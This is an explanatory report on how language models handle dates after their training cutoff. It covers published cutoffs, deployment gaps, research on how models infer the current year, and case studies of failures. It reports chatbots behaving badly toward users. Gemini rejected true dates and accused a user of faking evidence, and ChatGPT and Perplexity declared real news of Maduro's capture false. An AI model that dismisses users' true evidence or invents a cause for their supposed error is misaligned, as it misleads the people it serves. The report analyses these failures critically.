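# Training language models to treat dates after their cutoff as ordinary

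## Training cutoffs and the months a model is in use

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text that ends at a cutoff date, and people then use the model for months or years afterwards. Many models still act as if the cutoff date were the present. They give the wrong year or offer old facts as current ones, and some dismiss true recent news as an error, a fiction or a test. Developers can counter this with instructions to the model and with further training. Both remedies depend on how developers build models and how long they keep them in use.

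### Training, context and tools

The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, from public and private datasets and, in part, from the output of other models. A pre-trained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage that Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, calls post-training. A central part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. These examples contain far less text than the pre-training data, but they strongly influence how the model responds, including to questions about dates.

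When training stops, the developer freezes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. From then on, a response depends on those weights and on the context, which is all the text the model receives for that response. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or whoever runs the service and often includes today's date. The user's messages follow. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, working step by step before they answer, though users sometimes see only a summary of it. A model may also have tools such as web search, where the model writes a query, software runs it, and the results are added to the context as text.

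### Where the data ends

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Developers publish it, usually as the "knowledge cutoff", so that customers can tell which facts the model could have learned.

A single cutoff date can mislead. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two for each model. The "training data cutoff" is the date the data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Opus 4.7, both are January 2026. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but its reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Anthropic's own pages do not always distinguish the two dates. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for the general public, lists August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training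 data, but the developers' overview gives that as the reliable knowledge cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the help page uses the later of the two dates.

Old text inside new data explains part of the difference. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, who collected successive versions of the same documents and measured how well various models predicted each one. A model predicts familiar text better than unfamiliar text, so the version at which its predictions start to worsen indicates where its knowledge of that subject ends. In many cases this point came well before the stated cutoff. Because Ai2, a research institute, publishes the training data of its Olmo models, the team could look for causes in the data, and it found two. New web crawls pick up pages that nobody has revised for years,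 and deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text, can leave an older version of a page in the data even though a newer one existed.

The stages of training can also end at different times. Developers must assemble most of the pre-training text before the run gets far, but they can write fine-tuning examples many months later, and those examples may mention later events. They can also continue an existing model's pre-training on a smaller batch of newer text. Either route produces a model whose knowledge is more recent in some subjects than in others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind does not give the cause there, but later training on top of an older base would produce this pattern.

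Outside measurements also support this, though not conclusively. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events of 2021 to 2025 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and a statistical procedure finds the dates at which scores drop abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 on events up to February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later events. The second drop is close to January 2025, the cutoff Anthropic declares, but the first is almost two years earlier. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an initial pre-training run ended in early 2023 and was followed by smaller additions of later data. That is an outside guess, and fine-tuning could also explain the scores, because it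 can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even when it learned the answers in pre-training. Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions from the first period and 47% of those from the second.

Asking a model for its training cutoff is a poor way to find it. When Pęzik and colleagues asked, xAI's Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the cutoff xAI declares, and the measured drop in the model's scores matched xAI's date. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but OpenAI declares mid-2024, and the model's scores fell in September 2023. Unless fine-tuning or the context supplies the cutoff, a model can only infer the date from its training text. Some developers do supply it in the context. For example, Alibaba writes a cutoff into the system prompts of its newer Qwen models, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*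 (2026), a third-party table of published dates.

### The deployment gap

The deployment gap is the time between a model's training cutoff and the moment someone uses it. It includes the wait from cutoff to release, which is fixed for a given model, and the time since release, which grows for as long as the model is in use.

Between a model's cutoff and its release, the developer finishes training the model and tests it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this took under five months. The same third-party table, which cites OpenAI's own model page for the cutoff, lists a cutoff of 1 December 2025 and a release date of 23 April 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash took more than three times as long. Google released it on 19 May 2026, about sixteen months after its cutoff of January 2025. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, two official pages for different groups of customers, both give that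 cutoff, although several blogs gave January 2026, which would make the wait about four months.

Models released later in 2026 have shorter gaps between cutoff and release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's exact cutoff date, and LLM Reference, a third-party catalogue, lists its announcement date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states a cutoff fourteen months later than its predecessor's, and Google records the release dates of all Gemini models in its developer changelog. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic lists June 2026, apparently as the knowledge cutoff. Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the gaps below are measured from the end of that month.

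| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | just under 5 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | about 16 months |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | just under 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | about 5 months; about 19 in some domains |
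| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

These are minimum values, since a model's cutoff stays fixed while the model is in use. Developers rarely retrain a released model on newer text. Pęzik and colleagues say that doing so is impractical with large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model had learned before. Customers also have reason to want a model left unchanged. OpenAI offers fixed versions so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, and every Claude model name refers to one unchanging version.

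Claude Sonnet 4's training data ends in March 2025. Anthropic released the model that May and set its retirement for 15 June 2026. Over those thirteen months of service, the time since the cutoff grew from about two months to more than fourteen. If requests arrived evenly over the period, the average request came about eight months after the cutoff.

The gap may grow much longer for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud lists the model's retirement from Google's enterprise platform as 19 May 2027 "or later", nearly 28 months after its January 2025 cutoff. But on its other main channel, the Gemini API, Google has routed requests for the model to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026, though it still serves the older Gemini 2.5 models, which have the same cutoff, to existing users there "until further notice". Models whose weights anyone can download have no retirement date.

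A model cannot be finished before the last of its training text is written, so whenever anyone uses it, the true date is after its cutoff. A date past the cutoff is therefore ordinary and gives the model no reason to suspect the person or system that supplied it. If a system prompt instead gave a current date well before the cutoff, the likely explanation would be a misconfigured clock or a role-play.

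### Why a model cannot tell the time

A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text using only its weights and its context. It doesn't keep track of time, so the same context will produce the same probabilities on the day of the model's release and two years later.

The date can therefore reach a model only as text. An operator can put it in the system prompt, a user can mention it, or a tool can supply it. Search results include publication dates, and a model that can run commands, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can check the computer's clock. Often nobody supplies the date. When a developer sends requests directly to a model, without the standing instructions that a consumer product adds, the context may contain no date, and the model then falls back on a default it learned in training.

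The date reaches a model as text, so the model can discount it like any other claim in its context, and the same is true of search results. A news article from eight months after the cutoff reports things that the model's weights give it no reason to expect, and the model also has to judge the article's dateline. In practice, how much a model trusts a true date depends on its training, and may differ from how much trust the probabilities justify.

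### Newer knowledge and sensible conduct

People who complain that a model is "out of date" may want either of two fixes. One is to give it newer knowledge, by training a successor on more recent text or by supplying current documents when the model is used. The other is to teach it to act sensibly after its cutoff, whatever the cutoff date. Its answers then allow for the fact that months have probably passed and some of its facts are out of date. It looks things up when the answer may have changed, and it accepts a credible date or report from after its cutoff.

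Training on newer data moves a model's cutoff later, but there is still a gap between the cutoff and the model's release. The cutoff for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was fourteen months later than that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, about as large a jump as any developer made in 2026, yet the new model was released almost four months after its cutoff. If the old model treated the end of its training data as the present, and only the data changed, the new model would make the same mistake with a later year.

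Web search comes closer to closing the gap, because it brings current facts into the context without retraining. But it helps most when the model already assumes that time has passed since its cutoff, because the model has to decide to search and then accept the results. Pęzik and colleagues point out that models with search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date if its wording doesn't make this clear. A model that assumes no time has passed has little reason to check who holds an office or which version of a program is the latest. If it does check, it may take the results for mistakes.

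Models that know equally little about recent events can also behave differently when asked about them. The questions in *LLMLagBench* came with an instruction to write "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer. On events after their last drop in score, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.05 out of 2, GPT-OSS-120B 0.19, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 0.14. But Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and Gemma 13%. When the latter two did answer, they were mostly wrong. Size probably explains some of the difference, since a larger Gemma model declined 46% of the time, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Fine-tuning is the other obvious candidate. Sensible behavior also includes accepting a true account of events the model missed. The scores don't show whether a model that says it doesn't know would do this, because the questions included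 no current date or news reports.

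## Where a model's idea of the current year comes from

When nothing in its context gives the date, a model uses a default year learned in training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this default in two ways and found that the two arise at different stages of training. The associative current year is the year at which a model's verbs switch from past tense to present or future tense, and it comes from pre-training. The declarative current year is the year a model states when asked what year it is, and it settles only in fine-tuning.

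### The year in a model's verbs

Someone writing today about 1960 will write "there was", and about 2040 "there will be". A model that predicts text has to learn this pattern, and the point where the tense changes shows where the model places the present. van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the opening "In [year] there", filled in one year after another, and read off the probabilities of the next word. They added together the probabilities of "was" and "were", and did the same for "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year *y* in the range for which

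P(is, are or will | "In *y* there") > P(was or were | "In *y* there").

For the years 1950 to 2050, these five words account for more than 90% of the probability on average in each of the 13 models tested, so the rule leaves out little. The present and future go together because English often uses one form for both. For example, "In 2025 there is" may well continue with "an election scheduled".

Because a measure built on four words could depend on a quirk of the phrase, the team tried six other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and counted a dictionary-sized list of verbs. They also wrote twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The economy was strong in [year]", and compared the probability of each whole sentence with that of its present-tense version. The shift from past to present appeared in both tests.

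Facts were a much worse guide to the year than grammar, since a model can switch tense at 2023 and still name an Olympic host from years before. The team wrote 29 openings that name an event without its date, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", and the OLMo2 models, whose data ends in 2023, preferred the past tense even for events of 2026 and 2028. The team also asked about 18 things that recur, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The pre-trained OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, a real but outdated answer for 81%, and a made-up answer for the rest.

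### Verb tense and the end of the data

All 13 models were base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned, and their cutoffs are known. The associative year differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. Adding a month to the prompt ("In [year] [month] there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo2-7B, whose verbs did not switch until January 2029. The average error for the other twelve models was less than five months. The table shows five of the 13 models, with estimates from an older method in the last column.

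| Base model | Training data ends | Associative year | Associative month | Perplexity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | January 2020 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 | September 2018 |

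The older method comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), the study of successive document versions that Ai2 summarised. It measured perplexity, a score that is low when a model predicts a text well, on monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. *Dated Data* calls the month with the lowest score the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. As an estimate of where the training data ends, that month was off by an average of 2.71 years across the 13 models.

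That comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which Cheng and colleagues used to find the version of a source that a model has learned best. That version can be years older than the newest text in the data. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around the middle of 2019. The team found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023, most of which had come in through web crawls. The perplexity estimate was right about which Wikipedia text RedPajama had learned best, but it was years too early as an estimate of when the data ended. Verb tense gives a better estimate of that end date, probably because it draws on sentences about every subject and from every kind of source.

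OLMo2 makes it easier to see how the associative year forms, because its training data is public and its pre-training has two stages, first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. The associative year of OLMo2-1B was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. For the larger OLMo2-7B, it went from 2022 to 2024. The year held roughly steady within each stage, and later fine-tuning did not change it.

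van Adrichem and colleagues then asked what year one would get from the data by counting alone, with no neural network. One tally counted the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by each of the five verbs. A looser one counted every sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. Applying the same rule to the tallies gave 2020 and 2017 for the first stage, and 2024 and 2023 for the second. The tallies also predicted the models' tense probabilities, year by year, better than a baseline that knew only how common each tense is overall. The exact-phrase tally came closest.

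A model therefore doesn't need to reason about time to have an associative year. Learning how often people write "was" and "will" next to each year is enough. The result also suggests that a fairly small batch of text late in pre-training can shift the associative year, since the second stage is much smaller than the first.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The direct test would be to alter the dates in a pre-training collection and train a new model on it, which nobody did. The team relied on a change of data partway through training, in two models of one family, and on tallies drawn from only part of each stage's data. The looser tally for the first stage was also four or five years earlier than the models' idea of the current year, which it should match. Still, the models' idea of the year and both tallies all moved later at the same point in training, and it's hard to see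 what other than the data would cause that.

### The year a model states

To measure the declarative year, the team used ten prompts, took the model's most likely year for each, and rounded the average. They gave base models sentence openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is", and fine-tuned models questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The table shows the results for OLMo2. The last two rows show versions of the small model that the team fine-tuned.

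| Model and training so far | Average year stated | Standard deviation across prompts | Average probability of the stated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, after pre-training stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4.3% |
| 7B, after pre-training stage 1 | 2016 | 3.7 years | 5.0% |
| 1B, after pre-training stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
| 7B, after pre-training stage 2 | 2016 | 3.8 years | 5.7% |
| 1B, after fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
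| 7B, after fine-tuning | 2023 | 0 | 52.5% |
| 1B, team's own fine-tuning, full data | 2023 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 1B, team's own fine-tuning, no years in data | 2021 | 0 | 19.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the stated year depends on the wording of the prompt. The answers vary by 15 years in the small model after the second stage, and by two to four years in the other three base measurements. Those three average 2015 or 2016, at least seven years before the data ends. The models assign their answers a probability of about one in twenty, probably because "the year is" appears in web text from every year of the web's existence, and in a good deal of fiction, so no single continuation stands out. The answers also don't match the most frequent year in the pre-training data, which was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second.

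After fine-tuning, whenever the model answered a prompt with a year, the year was 2023. The probability of that answer rose about tenfold, and later stages of post-training hardly changed it. The most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples is also 2023.

Some of this change may come from the test. The base models completed unfinished text while the fine-tuned ones answered questions, and the team worked hard to find ten prompts that would get a year from both kinds of model. Ten different prompts could have given a different spread, but a change of prompts is unlikely to move the average by seven to twelve years and lead both models to the same answer.

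Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer the question it has been given, but it also shows the model thousands of examples in which certain years appear. To separate these effects, van Adrichem and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more and fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on the remaining 76% of the data. The resulting model answered nine of the ten prompts with a year. It still gave the same year each time, but that year was 2021, whereas a control model fine-tuned in the same way on the full data gave 2023.

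Learning to follow instructions is therefore enough to turn scattered answers into a single one. The year the model gives depends partly on the years in the examples. In the team's other experiments, adding a constant to every year in the fine-tuning data moved the stated year by about the same amount.

The source of the 2021 is less clear. Most of it must come from pre-training, perhaps helped by clues that a filter for numbers would miss, such as the name of a recent product or public figure. 2021 was also the model's associative year after its first stage of pre-training, but the associative year had already moved to 2023 when fine-tuning began, so the match may be a coincidence. The filter removed about a quarter of the examples, and the team trained only one such model. The experiment shows that the years in the data matter, but not that pre-training always leaves a default two years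 early.

When the prompt doesn't give the date, a chat model's answer to "what year is it?" depends on when people wrote its fine-tuning examples and which years those examples mention. If a developer trains a new base model on fresh text but reuses an old set of examples, the resulting model could well contain information about 2026 but give the year as 2024.

### Inside the network

After fine-tuning, both measures give a year close to the cutoff. They could still both come from one stored value, in which case a developer could correct both by changing it. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues intervened in the workings of OLMo2-7B while it processed a prompt.

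A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent what the network has computed about it so far. The team used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in these activations that carries one particular piece of information. Suppose the model reads "In 1950, there" in one run and "In 2040, there" in another. The method copies the value along the chosen direction from the second run into the first and changes nothing else. If that direction carries the relation between a year and the present, the first run should predict "will" or "is" instead of "was".

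The team found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22 of 32. A single dimension was enough to control the tense. Several checks show that this wasn't an accident of the method:

- Copying along a random direction produced the right tense in 14% of pairs, which is just the share of pairs where the tense had no need to change.
- In a network with random, untrained weights the method never succeeded.
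- Copying from phrases without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed and never reached 50%.
- Copying from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", succeeded more than 90% of the time in five early layers and then less and less.

The last check suggests that the early layers treat all year-like numbers alike and that only later layers separate years from other numbers. The team also switched off parts of the network at individual tokens. The largest effects on tense came from the early layers at the year and from the late layers at the final word, which fits the first result.

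The researchers liken this to the way models recall facts. Just as a model retrieves a capital when given a country, it retrieves "past" or "not past" when given a year. If that is right, the model has learned a separate label for each year instead of comparing years with a stored current year, so there is no single number to overwrite. This may be why a date in the system prompt usually doesn't change verb tense, even though it easily changes the stated year in several models.

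The team found no comparable mechanism for the declarative year. They wrote ten versions of each of four wordings ("What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:"), then switched off parts of the network and measured how much the probability of the first digits, such as "202", changed. Roughly the same tokens and layers mattered in every version of a given wording, but they differed from one wording to another. The most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time, probably because networks of this kind tend to direct spare attention there.

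This null result is weaker evidence than the positive result for verbs, because the search may have used the wrong method. The test registered only changes to the first three digits, so it could not distinguish 2021 from 2023. The team also appears to have run it on the pre-trained version of OLMo2-7B, before the declarative year had settled, and fine-tuning might later build a common mechanism. The tests do support the claim that the pre-trained model does not get both years from one stored value.

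### Why a model may date its cutoff too early

People keep writing about a month for years after it ends. Training data that ends in January 2026 will contain that month's daily news, but not the later annual reviews, court rulings, research papers, encyclopedia revisions and passing mentions. For January 2024, it will contain two years of such later writing. The data therefore contains less text about the months closest to the cutoff, and the model has less information about them than readers would expect from the official cutoff date. A model that estimates its cutoff from how much information it has about each month will tend to guess a date that is too early.

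This argument is based on how people write. Neither *Dated Data* nor LLMLagBench, the news-question test from 2025, measures the thinning directly, but LLMLagBench provides figures that fit the argument. For 23 models, Pęzik and colleagues list both the developer's cutoff and the cutoff the model gave when asked. The model's date was earlier than the developer's in 17 cases, the same to the month in six, and later in none. If the errors had no particular direction, some of the models' dates would have been later than the developer's.

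The test scores also suggest that models' knowledge gives out before the official end of their data. The last sharp drop in scores came before the month of the developer's cutoff in 17 of the 23 models, in the same month in three, and later in three. The median model's scores dropped about three months before the cutoff, while the median model's own estimate of its cutoff was about nine months early. Fine-tuning may again account for part of the drop in scores.

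Thin coverage can explain an error of months but is unlikely to explain one of years. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which was years too early. That month is also the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and people have copied ChatGPT's answers all over the web. GPT-OSS most likely repeated a sentence it had learned from such text. The smaller GPT-OSS model and OpenChat 3.5, an unrelated open model, gave the same month. The six exact matches don't look like estimates either. Four are Llama models from Meta, which suggests that Meta supplied the date in training or in the prompt.

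The error runs in the same direction in the Stanford figures. Of the 13 base models, eight have an associative year before the year of their cutoff, four have the right year, and only OLMo2-7B has a later one. Thin coverage could be the cause, but fine-tuning cannot, because these models had none. Llama 3.1-8B and two smaller Llama models have data up to December 2023, but they switch verb tense at 2022. Writers before and during 2022 used the present or future tense for that year, and by the end of 2023 writers using the past tense for it presumably did not yet outnumber them.

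New web crawls also contain old text, as Cheng and colleagues documented, and this would have the same effect. The Stanford figures are weak evidence that it plays a part. Falcon-RW and RedPajama, whose data comes largely from web crawls spanning several years, are each two years early. Three Pythia models and GPT-J, which learned from an older collection called the Pile, are either right or one year early. If thin coverage were the only cause, the error should be about the same for all of them. But there are too few models to tell how much each cause contributes.

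Models lag further behind in the facts they state than in the verbs they use. *Set the Clock* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which has a 2022 cutoff, mostly gave answers from earlier years, such as 2019, on a test of 20,000 questions whose answers change over time. Models in the Stanford test also gave outdated Olympic hosts and prize winners. For any one fact, the old answer has had years to accumulate mentions, while the new one has had only months.

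However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. This may be partly because the stated cutoff can leave out user-preference data collected after pre-training. If the stated cutoff is too early, a model that names an even earlier date is further from the truth than a comparison with the stated cutoff suggests.

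## Not knowing the date, giving stale answers and rejecting the date

People who complain that a chatbot "thinks it is 2024" may be describing any of four failures. Defaulting to a past year can contribute to all four, but the model is missing something different in each, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A model makes a wrong guess when its context doesn't give the date and it states a wrong year as fact. A model that says it can't know the date and offers a year as an estimate hasn't failed in this way, even if the estimate is off.

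A stale answer was true at the training cutoff, but the model presents it as true now. The model can avoid this by stating the date of its knowledge. For example, "the newest version I know of, as of January 2025, is version 4" stays true even if newer versions have come out since.

In date disbelief, a model rejects a true date or a true report of a recent event in its context because it falls after the training cutoff. The reason matters because people also tell models false things about recent events, and a model should reject some of those. One way to check the reason is to give the model an equally plausible claim, with equally good evidence, set in a year that its training data covers. If the model accepts that claim, the late date caused the original rejection.

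A model misapplies the date when it has the right date but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. It may even state the right date.

| Failure | What the context contains | What the model lacks | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guess | No date | The date | A line of text with the date, or an answer that admits to being an estimate |
| Stale answer | Often the date, but not the newer fact | The newer fact, and usually a reason to look for it | Search, and a habit of checking facts that change |
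| Date disbelief | A true date or true report | A sensible weighing of the evidence it already has | Different training, or confirmation from a source the model trusts more |
| Misapplied date | The right date | A step of reasoning | Working out the dates before answering |

Several of these failures can occur in one conversation. A wrong guess about the date does little harm if the model drops it as soon as someone mentions the date, but much more if the model rejects the correction.

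### Guessing the year

In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date on the Gemini website but gave the date as May 2024 in Google AI Studio, where developers try out models. Another user said that the website gives its models tools such as search, while AI Studio gives them none unless the user switches some on. If that is right, the model had access to the date on the website but had to guess it in AI Studio.

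Another user in the thread objected that AI Studio had given correct dates only days before. Neither user was speaking for Google, but both could be right, because Google may have supplied the date there for a while and then stopped.

The guess was eight months before Gemini 2.5's January 2025 cutoff, which is too early even for a model that treats the end of its training data as the present. Models tend to place their own cutoff too early, and this guess fits that pattern, though a single guess is weak evidence.

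Putting the date in the system prompt usually prevents a wrong guess, but operators need to supply it reliably. In January 2026, Futurism (2026) reported that Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above Google's search results, had given the current year as 2025. In another answer, it correctly gave 2026.

### Old facts with search switched on

A model that has the current date can still lack current facts. In *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (Tom's Guide, 17 September 2026), Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions. With web search on, Claude named the iPhone 17 as the current iPhone, although Apple had moved on to the iPhone 18 Pro.

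Claude may have answered from its weights even though search was available, in which case the remedy is for it to search more readily. It may also have searched but relied on a page from the previous year, in which case it needed to pay more attention to when the page was written.

Apple has released new iPhones almost every autumn for more than a decade, and the iPhone 17 came out in September 2025. In September 2026, a model trained on these facts could infer from the date alone that a newer phone probably exists, even if its training data never names one. It could then search, or at least include the age of its information in its answer.

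The comparison used five questions, so one wrong answer changes a chatbot's score by 20 percentage points, and chatbots often answer the same question differently on another day. The results are therefore too unreliable to rank the three products or estimate how often any of them gives stale answers. But they show that a leading chatbot could still give a stale answer in the autumn of 2026, with search available.

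Denying that a product exists is a different mistake from giving a stale answer. In *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists*, Gallagher, the editor-in-chief of the technology magazine T3, describes how ChatGPT told him that a phone already on sale did not exist. A stale answer would have named an older iPhone as the latest. When Gallagher asked about the best phone instead, ChatGPT had information about the iPhone 16 series and showed him pictures. Whether it used that information depended on how he worded the question.

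### Gemini and the year 2025

The thread about Gemini 2.5 begins with a fuller case of disbelief. On 3 April 2025, a user was working with the model on a script whose output contained dates in 2025. The user noticed that the model's reasoning trace described these dates as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine. When the user asked what day the model thought it was, it apologised and said that April 2025 was only about a year away.

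The user then wrote that today was 3 April 2025. According to the reasoning trace, the model's "internal clock" showed April 2024. The trace listed four possible explanations for the mismatch: the user had made a typing error (rated most likely), sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. The list did not include the possibility that the user was right. The reply gave the date as 3 April 2024 "according to my internal system clock and calendar data".

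The model had no such clock, so it most likely took the day and month from the user's message and replaced the year with its default. It did this about two months after its training cutoff, which shows that a model can reject the date soon after its cutoff. Nearly all of its training text would still have come from before 2025.

Other people in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* described the problems this caused them. One had asked for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts on a network. The model's replies kept attributing the problem to a wrong date in the environment, and the user looked for the cause before realising that the model had the year wrong. Another user gave it a picture from a security camera, and it replied that the year on the picture was wrong. This user eventually got it to accept the evidence by claiming to come from the future, but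 its replies still gave the current date as April 2024 and treated the evidence as information from 2025.

A better-known case followed seven months after the first complaint. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, reproduces his post about what happened.

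Karpathy told the model that it was 2025, and it rejected the date. When he gave it articles and images from that year, it replied that they were fake and kept giving new reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. It accused him of making the evidence with generative AI. It also claimed that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google image search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that they were artificial too.

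Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and reversed its position. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes the reply from a screenshot he posted: "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong." The model went back over the articles and images it had rejected, accepted them, and apologised for "gaslighting" him when he had been telling the truth. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), it also remarked on news it had missed, including Nvidia's valuation of $4.54 trillion and the Philadelphia Eagles' win over the Kansas City Chiefs.

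The search results and Karpathy's articles both placed the present in 2025. The difference was where the text came from. A user can invent an article and paste it into a conversation, but can't easily tamper with the results of a search the model runs itself, so it was reasonable for Gemini 3 to trust its own search more. It was much less reasonable to give so little weight to a series of articles and pictures that agreed with one another, especially when they supported only the claim that time had passed.

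Karpathy suspected that he had received an earlier version of the model with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the operator and the user gave the model conflicting dates, and it went with the operator's. Part of the fault would then lie with whoever wrote the prompt. But a stale prompt can't fully explain Gemini 3's behaviour, because other users saw similar doubts in its responses when the system prompt gave the correct date. Some of them also saw reasoning traces that described the search results as doubtful, so turning on search doesn't always fix the problem.

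After searching the web, the model explained its mistake. It wrote that its training data ended in 2024, which is roughly right, and that without the web it had been "completely convinced" that it was in the past. But old training data only explains why the model's first guess was wrong. A model with old data can still accept the year printed in a newspaper. A developer's fine-tuning examples may teach a model to reject that year instead, but that is a separate question.

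### Denying the capture of Maduro

A model can also reject an event when nobody has mentioned the date. On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, found that ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search-based answer service, were denying it. He asked Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, to comment on the errors. *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right.

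ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Its answer suggested that the confusion might have come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or sanctions and criminal charges mistaken for military action. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

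If Barrett had asked who governed Venezuela and a chatbot had named Maduro, the answer would have been stale. Here the question contained the news, and the chatbots rejected it. They had less evidence than Gemini 3, which had seen articles and pictures, and a model shouldn't accept that a president has been overthrown merely because a user mentions it. But without confirmation, a model is only justified in saying "I have no record of this, and it may have happened since my training data ends". Both chatbots instead declared the report false and told the user where the supposed mistake had come from.

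Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. On 5 January, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which works with CJR, asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency in deciding when to search.

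Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. An automated router selects which questions need a search, based on their wording and context. The companies don't publish how this routing works. A router might classify a question about a president as answerable from the model's stored knowledge, and the model would then answer without the day's reports.

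Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett and found the problem gone. He suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand. His result also fits the Tow Center's explanation, since the router could have handled his query differently without any patch. Neither Marcus nor the Tow Center had access to OpenAI's records. ChatGPT probably answered Barrett without searching, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

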